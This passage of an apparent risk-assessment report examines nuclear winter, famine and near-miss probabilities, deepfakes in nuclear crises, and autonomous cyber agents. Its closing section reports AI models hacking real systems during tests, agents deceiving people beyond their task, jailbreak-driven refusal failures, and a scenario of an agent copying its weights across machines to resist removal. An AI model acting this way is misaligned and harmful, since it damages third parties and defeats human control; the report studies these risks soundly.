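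With less sunlight reaching the ground, the surface cools and rainfall declines. In simulations of a war between the United States and Russia, the cooling matches or exceeds that of the coldest part of the last ice age (Ross, 2025, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*). The hot soot also destroys ozone, so when the smoke thins and sunlight returns, more of it is ultraviolet. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) reports peak ozone losses of about 75 percent worldwide after a war that puts 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. Six to ten years later, the ultraviolet index in the tropics is above 35, and the World Health Organization classes 11 or higher as extreme.

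Xia's team took simulated weather for six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 million tonnes, and fed it into models of four crops (maize, rice, soybeans and wheat) and of ocean fisheries. With 5 million tonnes, the calories from those crops fall by 7 percent over the first five years, a bigger drop than any since records began in 1961. They fall by 50 percent with 47 million tonnes and by about 90 percent with 150 million.

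To estimate how many people would die from lost harvests, the team assumed that countries stop trading food, eat their stores, and feed people half of the grain that livestock would have eaten. Within each country, as many people as possible get a survival ration of 1,911 calories a day. Everyone else gets nothing and counts as starving by the end of the second year. The first five rows show wars between India and Pakistan.

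| Soot in the stratosphere (million tonnes) | Weapons on cities | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
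| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The figures in the last column depend heavily on the assumption that trade ends, so they are not a forecast. If people ate all the crops now grown for livestock, wasted nothing at home and shared food equally across the world, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. That is unlikely after a nuclear war, but it means that in all five India–Pakistan scenarios the size of the famine depends on politics as well as the weather. The fifth scenario also assumes that 500 weapons are used, more than the 360 India and Pakistan have between them.

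Other omissions make the estimates too low. Robock and colleagues note that the models leave out the loss of fertiliser, seeds, transport and labour, as well as fallout and ultraviolet radiation. With slightly different assumptions about diet and waste, they estimate that famine after a war between the United States and Russia would kill about 6 billion people.

### Would the soot rise high enough?

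The most serious challenge to these estimates came from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. Most climate studies start with a chosen amount of soot already high in the atmosphere. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner et al., 2018) also modelled the fireball and the fires for the war with a hundred bombs. The fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below the usual 5 million, but nearly all of it stayed below 12 kilometres, where rain removed it. The cooling was much smaller than in earlier studies, and no simulation produced a nuclear winter.

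When the Los Alamos team instead placed 5 million tonnes of soot at a height of 9 to 13 kilometres, their climate model gave much the same result as everyone else's. So the two sides mostly agree about what high-altitude soot would do, but disagree about the fires that would produce it.

Robock and others replied that the Los Alamos team's simulation had too little fuel and too much wind, left out the heat that clouds release as they form (which would push smoke higher), and stopped the fire too early. In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the Los Alamos scientists ran the model again with more fuel and defended their choices of wind and stopping time. They agreed that the clouds need more research and conceded that their model had not produced a firestorm, but argued that one is unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete. Outsiders have had trouble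 checking these calculations because the data and code are hard to obtain, according to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system*.

At Lawrence Livermore, a second weapons laboratory, Wagman, Lundquist and colleagues (2020) found in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* that the effect on climate depends on how much fuel burns. If each fire burns 10 kilograms of fuel per square metre, the global climate is unaffected. In the same models, if each burns 160 kilograms and a hundred such firestorms occur at once, the soot reaches the stratosphere and cools the surface for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier simulations. This is probably the most useful result in the dispute over nuclear winter, because people can measure how much there is to burn in a modern city.

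The dispute also has a political side. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) argues that if nuclear winter is real, a country that fired its whole arsenal would destroy itself even if nobody fired back. A first strike would then make no sense. Ross observes that university scientists have mostly found severe effects, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have mostly doubted them. He thinks institutional interests help explain the split. They may, but Livermore's results don't fit the pattern very well, and knowing where scientists work doesn't settle physical questions such as how concrete burns.

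Newer climate models also show cooling, but by different amounts. University of Exeter's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* describes a 2026 simulation in which a small regional war cools the Northern Hemisphere by about 1°C in the first year and disrupts the climate for about six. *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war* (Cheung, Kushner and colleagues, 2025) used a Canadian model with 12 to 24 million tonnes of soot. More than two-thirds of the soot stayed below about 15 kilometres and was gone within a year. With the smallest amount, the Earth's surface warmed briefly in the first summer before a longer cooling. The paper also cites an older estimate of 20 to 290 million tonnes for a full-scale war, so the standard figure of 150 million is much less certain than it looks.

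A National Academies committee reviewed the evidence but ran no models of its own, and fallout was outside its remit. It judged that scientists understand the climate fairly well but know far less about how a war would unfold, how cities would burn and how societies would respond, and that the uncertainty accumulates from one step to the next. It therefore gave no estimate of cooling or deaths for any war, and asked for an organised comparison of models. Robock and colleagues cite the review in support of nuclear winter. It supports the step from high-altitude smoke to cooling, but not the steps before it. A United Nations panel is due to report on the same questions in 2027.

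Nuclear war could also spread harm by means other than soot. *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, argues that even a limited exchange could set off failures in food, water, power and finance far from any explosion. This seems likely, though nobody has reliably quantified it.

### Why extinction is much less likely

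If the worst row of the table is right, about 1.4 billion of the 6.7 billion people living in the study's countries in 2010 would still have food after two years. Australia would do comparatively well because its wheat harvest holds up in the simulations, and New Zealand would suffer less than most countries. No published famine estimate comes close to human extinction.

The atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, who helped originate the nuclear winter theory, is more pessimistic. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the notice for a lecture he gave at Stanford University, puts deaths from explosions in the hundreds of millions and deaths from fallout at about a tenth of that. Environmental damage and social breakdown could kill ten times as many people as the explosions, a number close to the world's population. Toon compares a nuclear winter to the asteroid impact that wiped out about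 three-quarters of known species 66 million years ago, although he calls the impact more extreme. One estimate puts the impact's soot at 15,000 million tonnes, a hundred times as much as in the largest war scenario.

Specialists' forecasts show the same gap between catastrophe and extinction. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, the median nuclear expert estimated an 8 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 0.55 percent chance that they would cause extinction. Forecasters with strong records on other questions put these chances at 4 percent and 0.074 percent. Both groups judged extinction to be at least fourteen times less likely than the loss of a tenth of humanity.

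It is less clear whether the survivors could rebuild. In most simulations the soot clears within about a decade, and some countries would keep their libraries, tools and trained people. But permanent collapse is harder to dismiss than extinction, because it would only require that the survivors fail to recover.

### Near misses and the yearly probability

Nuclear war has come close enough that its probability is clearly not negligible. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American destroyers dropped practice charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. One officer later said that the captain believed war had begun and ordered his crew to ready the torpedo, but that Vasili Arkhipov, another senior officer on board, talked him out of it. Other veterans dispute parts of this account. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds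 of war afterwards at between one in three and even.

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles, and ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alarm. Petrov could not launch missiles himself, and his superiors might well have reached the same conclusion without him.

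Some people take such episodes as proof that the world has been lucky. Others reply that the safeguards worked, since someone caught the mistake each time. The yearly risk is the number of near misses per year multiplied by the chance that each one ends in war, and we have much better historical evidence for the first number than the second. With one serious near miss every ten years, the risk is 1 percent a year if one in ten leads to war, and 0.1 percent if one in a hundred does. Even if the Cuban missile crisis was the only real danger, Kennedy's lower figure spread over 81 years is about 0.4 percent a year.

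Those 81 years since Nagasaki, without another nuclear attack, are the other evidence. If the risk is *p* each year, the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − *p*)⁸¹:

- at 0.1 percent a year, 92 percent;
- at 1 percent a year, 44 percent;
- at 3 percent a year, about 8 percent;
- at 10 percent a year, about 1 in 5,000.

The record therefore practically rules out a steady risk of 10 percent a year and is some evidence against 3 percent. It is only about twice as likely under a risk of 0.1 percent as under 1 percent, so it provides little basis for choosing between them. The risk has also varied. Only the United States had the bomb until 1949, and 1962 was far more dangerous than most years.

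The experts' estimate of an 8 percent chance by 2100 works out to about 0.1 percent a year, but it covers only a war that kills a tenth of humanity, so the risk of any nuclear war must be higher.

### Nuclear power

Reactors use the same chain reaction as nuclear weapons, and two of them have produced well-known disasters. The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986 killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months and spread radioactive material over much of Europe. The World Health Organization later estimated that up to 9,000 people in the most contaminated countries would eventually die of cancers from the radiation. Other estimates run to 16,000 for the whole of Europe, and Greenpeace gave 93,000. The estimates differ so much because a few thousand extra cancers can't be detected among many millions. Researchers instead have to multiply very small doses by very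 large populations, and they disagree about whether the harm from such doses is proportional to the dose. Even Greenpeace's figure is less than 1 percent of 10 million deaths.

In March 2011, a tsunami cut off cooling at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, and the fuel in three reactors melted. The earthquake and tsunami killed nearly 20,000 people. Japan's government has attributed one death to the radiation, that of a worker with lung cancer. Officials link about 2,300 deaths in the prefecture, mostly of old people, to the evacuation and the upheaval that followed.

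Nuclear power accidents come closer to the threshold for a global catastrophe in economic cost than in deaths. The Japanese government expects Fukushima to cost about 23 trillion yen, somewhat under $200 billion. One of the highest estimates for Chernobyl is $700 billion over thirty years, or 7 percent of the $10 trillion threshold.

However, the test concerns the worst plausible accident, and Fukushima could have been worse. During the crisis, the head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission drew up a scenario in which a pool of used fuel lost its water and burned. People might then have had to leave areas up to 250 kilometres away, including Tokyo. Greater Tokyo produced about $2 trillion a year at the time, so Japan would have had to lose all of that output for five years to reach the $10 trillion threshold, and many people and companies would have resumed work elsewhere. The disaster would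 have been larger than any that a rich country has known in peacetime, but probably still below the threshold.

Reactor accidents also don't spread easily. Fallout thins out with distance, and a meltdown in one country doesn't cause a meltdown in the next. Major accidents are more frequent than nuclear wars, with three at commercial plants in about seventy years (Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl and Fukushima). People can recover from them, although the land around Chernobyl is still closed after forty years. Regulators have good reason to work hard at preventing these accidents, but the accidents fall below the threshold for catastrophic risk.

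Nuclear power can still contribute to a catastrophe by helping a state build weapons. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The danger comes mainly from enrichment and reprocessing plants, which can contribute to nuclear war even if no reactor ever melts down.

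## Deepfakes as a catastrophic risk

Deepfakes have cost billions of dollars and hurt a great many people, mostly through fraud and sexual abuse. This harm is far below 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. Deepfakes could contribute to harm on that scale if a forgery misled someone who can order the use of nuclear weapons, or if people stopped believing genuine evidence when their lives depended on it.

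### Fraud, sexual abuse and politics

Fraud is the best-measured harm from deepfakes. According to Bug's *Globalni gubici dosegnuli 3,7 milijardi USD*, recorded losses from deepfake fraud totalled $3.7 billion between January 2020 and June 2026. About $2.5 billion of that was lost in 2025, up from $335 million in 2024. Nearly half the total was lost through social media, where swindlers mostly used fake videos of well-known people to advertise bogus investments. The total includes only confirmed cases with a documented loss, so the true figure is surely higher. Palmer (2026), in *Deepfakes Are Becoming a Costly Reality for Businesses, Report Warns*, describes a survey in which three quarters of cybersecurity leaders said their organisation had faced a suspected deepfake incident in the past year. A quarter of the victims had lost more than $1 million.

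Total payment fraud gives a rough upper limit on losses from deepfake fraud. IBTimes UK's *What Is a Deepfake?* reports that payment fraud of every kind cost Britain $1.74 billion in 2025. If the whole world lost the same share of its economic output, and every case involved deepfakes, the total would be about $50 billion a year, or half of 1 percent of $10 trillion. Single cases are far smaller. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $26 million after a video call with fake versions of senior executives. A fraud would have to be nearly forty times as large to reach even the threshold in California's law, which is $1 billion from one incident.

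Deepfake sexual abuse has probably hurt more people. *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon*, a 2024 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites an estimate that 96 percent of AI-made videos online in 2019 were intimate images of people who had not agreed to them. It puts the number of victims in the millions, many of them children. This is a serious social problem, but the number of victims is far below the 830 million people killed or seriously harmed that the widest definitions of global catastrophe require.

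A candidate withdrew from Turkey's 2023 presidential election after an allegedly AI-made sex tape circulated. That same month, a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon caused a brief dip in American share prices, which recovered once people learned that there had been no explosion. People can no longer reliably spot such fakes. When CSIS asked nearly 1,300 North Americans to tell real images, audio and video from AI-made ones, they were right 51.2 percent of the time, about as often as they would have been by guessing.

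### How a forgery could reach a nuclear decision

*How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Dumbacher, 2025) starts from how little time a US president would have to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia can both launch their missiles as soon as they detect an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. An American missile can reach its target within half an hour, and nobody can recall it. The president doesn't need anyone's agreement to give the order.

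When American sensors report an attack, officials try to confirm it from other sources, which may include satellite data on military sites, recent statements by foreign leaders, foreign news and social media. They could come across a deepfake during these checks, or a leader could see one on a phone. Dumbacher notes that President Trump and his advisers sometimes repost deepfakes. In her most extreme scenario, a fake convinces a leader that an enemy's first strike is under way. Her milder examples are easier to believe. A president who has just watched a fake video might mistake a Russian missile test for the start of an attack, or a Chinese live-fire exercise for an assault on an American ally.

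Herbert Lin, a researcher at Stanford University, is more concerned about quantity. He argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation* that language models let people with little expertise produce enormous amounts of false material. Excerpts in Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment* (2026) describe how analysts must treat each plausible false lead as if it might be real. Checking these leads leaves leaders less time to think.

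Lin sets out three scenarios: a crisis over Taiwan, a confrontation between the United States and North Korea, and a NATO exercise that sets off a crisis in Europe. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) describes them as hypothetical but plausible. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Social Media Storms and Nuclear Early Warning Systems* (2020) used much the same three settings, and added India and Pakistan, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. Such scenarios show that nuclear war could start this way, but not how likely it is.

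### Fakes in real crises

In March 2022, a few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, a deepfake showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their weapons. Ukraine's government had warned people to expect such a video. Zelensky answered with a real one the same day, and the army kept fighting.

The "dirty bomb" scare of October 2022 was much more dangerous. A dirty bomb uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. Russia claimed that Ukraine was about to set one off and blame Moscow, when about 25,000 Russian troops risked being trapped near Kherson. The political scientist Polina Sinovets thinks the world came very close to a second Cuban Missile Crisis. *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat* (Drollette, 2026) summarises her argument that Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation to justify in advance a possible Russian nuclear strike.

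*The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater* reports that the director of the CIA later spoke of a "genuine risk" that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons that autumn. But deepfakes probably had little to do with it. CSIS's *Six Days in October* follows the campaign day by day and describes telephone calls between defence ministers, a letter to the United Nations, military briefings and state media reports. Russia's foreign ministry did publish photographs, but Slovenia's government pointed out that one was from 2010 and showed smoke detectors.

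The United States, Britain and France rejected Russia's claim almost immediately, but they couldn't work out why Russia was making it. CSIS lists five possible reasons and considers the evidence consistent with both preparation for a nuclear strike and a sincere but mistaken fear of Ukraine. President Biden said at the time that he did not know the reason, and software that detects forged videos could not have identified it.

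AI-made fakes played a larger part in the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, which followed a terrorist attack that killed 26 people in Kashmir. One deepfake showed Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two fighter jets. The News Minute's *Deepfakes, voice clones and AI images amplified disinformation on India-Pak conflict* reports that the deepfake reached prime-time television debates before fact-checkers exposed it. South Asian Voices describes fakes of both prime ministers admitting defeat, and false reports that India had hit a Pakistani nuclear base. Much of the footage accompanying those reports came from other wars, such as the one in Gaza.

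SIPRI specialists differ in emphasis on how close the India-Pakistan conflict came to disaster. Wan (2026), in *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, argues that AI-enabled disinformation "could easily have spiralled" into a longer conflict and possibly a nuclear confrontation. He cites a newspaper report that India's forces spent 15 percent of their time countering false news. But SIPRI's 2026 yearbook, quoted in Newswav's *India, Pakistan developing new nuclear weapon delivery systems*, found that both sides deliberately kept the conflict conventional. According to The Tribune's *AI-driven fake content risked India-Pakistan nuclear clash*, India's army chief said that Pakistan's director of military operations made no nuclear threat in a call to his Indian counterpart. None of these accounts identifies an order that either government gave because of a fake.

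The clearest case of a fake changing a military decision is a 2008 phone call made without AI. During the terrorist attacks on Mumbai that November, a man posing as India's foreign minister called Pakistan's president and threatened war. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the air force then spent nearly a day on its highest alert. AI makes this kind of impersonation easier. Baig describes how, in 2025, someone used an AI imitation of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice to contact his foreign counterparts.

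### How likely is the whole chain?

A forgery can lead to nuclear war only if someone makes it, people believe it, it reaches the decision makers, it survives their checks, and it changes what they decide. The chance of all five steps happening is the product of the chances of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened.

The figures below are invented to show how the arithmetic works. The second column gives averages across all crises between nuclear-armed states. The other two columns split those crises into the ordinary 90% and the worst 10%, in which analysts are overloaded and leaders already expect an attack.

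| Step | Average of all crises | Ordinary nine-tenths | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone makes a relevant forgery | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| People believe it at first | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| It reaches decision makers | 30% | 25% | 75% |
| It survives their checks | 5% | 1% | 41% |
| It leads them to use nuclear weapons | 2% | 1% | 11% |
| All five steps | 1 in 7,400 | 1 in 89,000 | 1 in 66 |

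Multiplying the averages gives

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.000135,

or 1 in 7,400. Even with a forgery almost certain and half the public fooled, the product is tiny. But it is also wrong, because it treats the steps as unrelated. The true chance for a crisis picked at random is a tenth of 1 in 66 plus nine-tenths of 1 in 89,000, which comes to about 1 in 650. That is eleven times higher, although every average is the same. Nearly all the risk comes from the worst tenth of crises, where the same pressures weaken several safeguards at once.

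With one such crisis every five years, the yearly risk would be about 0.03 percent if the steps fail together and 0.003 percent if they don't. Experts consulted by the Open Nuclear Network (2026) put the chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and China by 2030 at 1.3 percent, or roughly 0.3 percent a year. Only the higher figure, 0.03 percent, would add noticeably to that. The experts' estimate for 2030 rises far more, to 3.4 percent, if the United States stations nuclear weapons in the region.

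The table leaves out some routes to nuclear use. A crisis can produce hundreds of forgeries, and each is another chance for the checks to fail. A fake might also lead to a conventional strike first, with the nuclear decision coming days later for reasons no longer connected to the fake.

### Would the checks hold?

Sceptics have a good case, because a video can't make a missile appear on radar. In January 2018 Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly warned residents that a missile was on its way and took 38 minutes to correct the warning. Many people panicked, but the military could see that there was no missile. *Pyrite or Panic?* (Wilde 2025) argues that better institutions can protect against deepfakes where digital tools fall short. Early-warning crews who compare several kinds of sensor are a good example.

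It is also unclear how much deepfakes add to older methods of deception. CSIS found that people who spread false stories had used relatively little AI, because misleading edits and real pictures with false captions still worked well. Even without deepfakes, Indian and Pakistani television would have had plenty of false footage to show in May 2025.

However, radar can show only whether a missile is in the air. It can't show whether an enemy is about to launch one, which Western governments needed to know in October 2022. Forged orders, speeches and telephone calls are false evidence about what an enemy is about to do. Some of the checks also depend on one another. Officials who turn to social media and foreign news to confirm a warning may find the same forgery in several places and count it as several sources.

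Leaders also have little time to decide whether to launch. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) agrees with the sceptics that leaders will keep humans in charge of that decision. But it puts the traditional time for making it at 15 to 30 minutes, and warns that hypersonic weapons may cut this to less than ten. Leaders under such pressure tend to fix on the first idea they hear. The paper adds that deepfakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers.

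The sceptics are probably right about a fake that arrives in peacetime, when officials have hours to check it and no reason to expect an attack. Their case is weaker in a crisis where people are already dying. The worst situation would be a false alarm from the sensors, as in 1983, combined with a forgery that seems to confirm it.

Dumbacher's remedies would help most in those crises. She suggests giving intelligence staff a fixed period to validate the evidence, or requiring a president to consult congressional leaders before a first strike. She thinks accuracy should come before speed because the United States could still retaliate after absorbing an attack. Based on the table's figures, halving the 41 percent chance that a forgery passes checks in the worst crises would cut the total risk almost in half.

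### When people stop believing real evidence

Deepfakes also give people a reason to doubt things that are true. A politician can dismiss a genuine recording as AI-made, an advantage known as the "liar's dividend". The Cairo Review's *The Future of Democracy in the Age of Deepfakes* cites Donald Trump's false claim that Kamala Harris's campaign used AI to make pictures of large crowds. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of the war in Sudan, distinguishes deepfakes, which get people to believe something false, from the suspicion of deepfakes, which leads them to reject something true.

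Some evidence suggests that this is happening. CSIS reports that Russia's AI-made fakes have made Ukrainians much more sceptical of everything they see online, and that both sides in the Israel-Hamas war have dismissed real footage as fake.

Widespread distrust could cost many lives if people ignored a genuine warning. If distrust of health advice raised the death toll of a pandemic by a fifth, from a baseline of 50 million, 10 million more people would die. Distrust could also prolong wars, for example if one side mistook a sincere offer to stop fighting for a forgery. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites formal models in which propaganda obstructs peace by making two populations disagree about who is likely to win, and adds that deepfakes make it harder for enemies to verify what the other side has done.

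Researchers could measure part of this loss of trust by separately tracking how often people reject real videos. Overall accuracy, the usual measure, can stay the same while trust falls. Suppose people see equal numbers of real and fake videos, and accept 80 percent of the real ones and 60 percent of the fakes. They judge 60 percent of all the videos correctly. If a few years later they accept 50 percent of the real ones and 30 percent of the fakes, their accuracy is still 60 percent, but they now reject half of the real videos instead of a fifth. Researchers would need to repeat the test each year with fresh videos, in many countries.

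Connecting that figure to deaths would be much harder. Researchers would need to show that people who reject more genuine evidence also ignore evacuation orders or refuse vaccines, and that deepfakes are the reason. Deepfakes contributed very little to the great damage done by false claims about COVID-19 vaccines, and trust in many institutions was falling before the technology existed. Nobody knows how much distrust would make a society fail to deal with an emergency.

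The trend may also reverse. Camera makers and AI companies are adopting Content Credentials, a standard that attaches a signed record of origin to a file. If most genuine footage carried such a record, people would have a better reason to trust it than they had before deepfakes.

### The verdict on deepfakes

Deepfakes can't cause a global catastrophe by themselves, and could contribute to one only during a nuclear crisis or perhaps a pandemic. A forgery can spread around the world in minutes, but the deaths would come from the war that followed. Almost anyone can make one. CSIS found that half an hour of speech in a cloned voice cost less than $10. But only nine governments could respond with nuclear weapons, so changing how they check warnings is likely to do more good than trying to catch every forger.

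There is no reliable estimate of the yearly probability that deepfakes will cause a catastrophe. Societies can recover from fraud and political scandal, and their chances of recovering from a nuclear war would not depend on whether a deepfake had helped start it. Deepfakes also provide no separate route to extinction.

The case for calling deepfakes a "contributing cause" depends on the checks failing together in the worst crises. The Mumbai telephone call and the confusion of May 2025 make that believable, but they don't prove it. If the checks mostly fail independently, "below threshold" would be the better verdict, because deepfakes would add too little to the risk of nuclear war.

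## Autonomous cyber systems as a catastrophic risk

The most expensive cyberattack on record caused about $10 billion in damage, a thousandth of the $10 trillion that would clearly count as a global catastrophe. People planned that attack and set its limits. Software that chooses its own targets and adapts might do more damage, and such software became much more capable in 2026.

### What past attacks cost

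The costliest cyberattack on record is NotPetya, a worm that Russia released against Ukraine in June 2017. A worm is malicious software that spreads from one computer to the next by itself. NotPetya wiped about a tenth of Ukraine's computers, according to a Ukrainian official, and also reached foreign companies. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) puts the damage at $10 billion, based mainly on a study of eight companies outside Ukraine. Those companies lost $1.8 billion, and businesses that depended on them lost another $7.3 billion in revenue. The total may be too high, because competitors picked up some of the lost sales, or too low, because it leaves out Ukraine, which had three quarters of the infections.

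A month earlier, another worm, WannaCry, had caused between $1 billion and $4 billion in damage. No other worm of this kind caused a billion dollars in damage between 2009 and 2025, so the historical rate is about one every eight years.

John Halstead, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argued in 2025 that such losses are too small to suggest a catastrophe. He told Transformer, in *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, that even very large attacks usually cost hundreds of millions of dollars. He is right if "catastrophe" means $10 trillion in losses. But NotPetya did ten times the damage needed to meet the threshold in California's law, and would have counted as catastrophic under that law if a frontier model had carried it out without meaningful human oversight.

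### Why the record may not be a limit

Both worms could easily have been worse. WannaCry infected about 230,000 computers in seven hours, until a security researcher registered a web address that acted as an off switch. Infections had been doubling roughly every 1.2 hours. Eight more hours at that rate would have given

230,000 × 2^(8/1.2) ≈ 23 million computers.

Five hours after that, the worm would have run out of computers to infect, so its growth must have slowed. Owners would also have disconnected their machines. NotPetya's makers designed it to hit Ukraine, but it spread to the rest of the world by accident.

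Halstead and Righetti estimate that worst-case versions of the two worms would have caused about $100 billion in damage. They use $150 billion as a rough upper limit for a worm today, based on scenarios from the insurance market Lloyd's in which a worm locks 30 to 73 million computers.

This record is also partly due to how few people could make such a weapon. Both worms relied on attack code that leaked from the US National Security Agency. Between 1998 and 2005, when security was weaker, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands or millions of machines. Better security ended that, and states carried out the recent large attacks. If AI made individuals capable of such attacks again, the number of possible attackers would rise from a few dozen governments to tens of thousands of people.

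Halstead and Righetti asked security experts and successful forecasters to suppose that an open-weight AI model without safeguards enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write code as powerful as the NSA's. Under that assumption, the median estimate of the chance of a worm causing $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected losses rose to tens of billions of dollars a year. These figures are rough because only 17 to 21 people answered each round. They also exclude worms that change after release, as a truly autonomous system would.

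### A weapon that copies itself

*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) makes the most detailed case that autonomous systems break with this history. Dubber and Lazar expect governments to build AI agents that plan and carry out whole cyber operations, and to use them against electricity, fuel and water supplies, because threatening civilians is a powerful means of coercion. A small state that can't afford nuclear weapons might also want a "cyber dead hand", which would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed its government. Rivalry would push states to deploy these agents before testing them properly.

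A robot tank that escaped its makers' control would soon run out of fuel and ammunition, but an autonomous cyber agent needs neither. It could copy itself onto computers in many countries, split its weights among them and keep duplicates of each piece. If defenders shut down some of the machines, the others would replace them. Dubber and Lazar think that removing such an agent completely could require rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications.

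Their definition of catastrophe is looser than a threshold of 10 million deaths. They put the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed about 230,000 people, at the lower end. Their argument could therefore be sound even if no such agent could cause a global catastrophe in the stricter sense. To cause one, an agent would have to get into important systems, spread, do lasting physical damage and defeat attempts at recovery.

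### Getting in

Dubber and Lazar conceded that no AI system could yet reliably run an operation from start to finish. According to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans*, the International AI Safety Report reached the same conclusion in early 2026, because AI agents lost track of long attacks and failed to recover from simple errors.

That is out of date. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test on a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 it completed. An older OpenAI model failed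 every time.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, that no security team was watching, and that the network was small and unlike most companies' systems. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But the centre thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided.

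Price matters here as much as skill. A typical successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. If the same attack worked against only one real company in a hundred, a thousand attempts would cost $168,000 and produce about ten break-ins.

OpenAI rates both models "Critical" for cyber, the highest level in its framework, and AISI considers its own result consistent with that rating. A model reaches this level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal, or if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without help. The rating describes what a model can do when nothing restrains it, so it does not estimate how likely a disaster is.

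Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 39 percent of "Hard" challenges on real software and hardware, up from 17 percent for its predecessor, but none in the "Elite" category.

Safeguards keep most customers from using these abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model refuses 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests in tests that use tricks to get around its rules. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, there would be a 59 percent chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeded, so OpenAI also has to watch for users who keep trying. Nobody can monitor the users of an open-weight model in this way, and Britain's cyber centre expects open models with comparable abilities during 2027.

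### Would a model slip out of control?

Several AI models have already attacked real targets that nobody meant them to attack. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error gave the models internet access. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

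AISI also had an incident while comparing seven models over 122 runs. Some agents went beyond their task and tried to deceive real people, which nobody had told them to do. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, so, as CyberScoop reports, the agents did not escape from a sealed environment. In Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, the institute accepts that its design choices partly enabled this behaviour. Errors in the setup had led agents to conclude, wrongly, that the task had no permitted solution.

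Evidence is mixed on whether newer models behave better. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model stays within its authorised limits better than its predecessor. However, AISI found that, in simulations, the model attacked the software supply chain without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both findings can be true, since a model may improve on average but get worse in one kind of situation.

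These incidents make the first part of Dubber and Lazar's scenario, the loss of control, much easier to believe. They are weaker evidence for the rest, because a model that oversteps while pursuing a task is still very different from one that installs itself on other people's machines and resists removal.

### Spreading and hiding

NotPetya took up a few hundred kilobytes, which an ordinary connection of 100 megabits a second can send in a fraction of a second. On the same connection, one copy of a two-terabyte model would need

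(2 × 10¹² × 8) ÷ 10⁸ = 160,000 seconds,

or about 44 hours, and few computers could run it on arrival. Such a model could not double its numbers every 1.2 hours, although it would move much faster between data centres with better connections.

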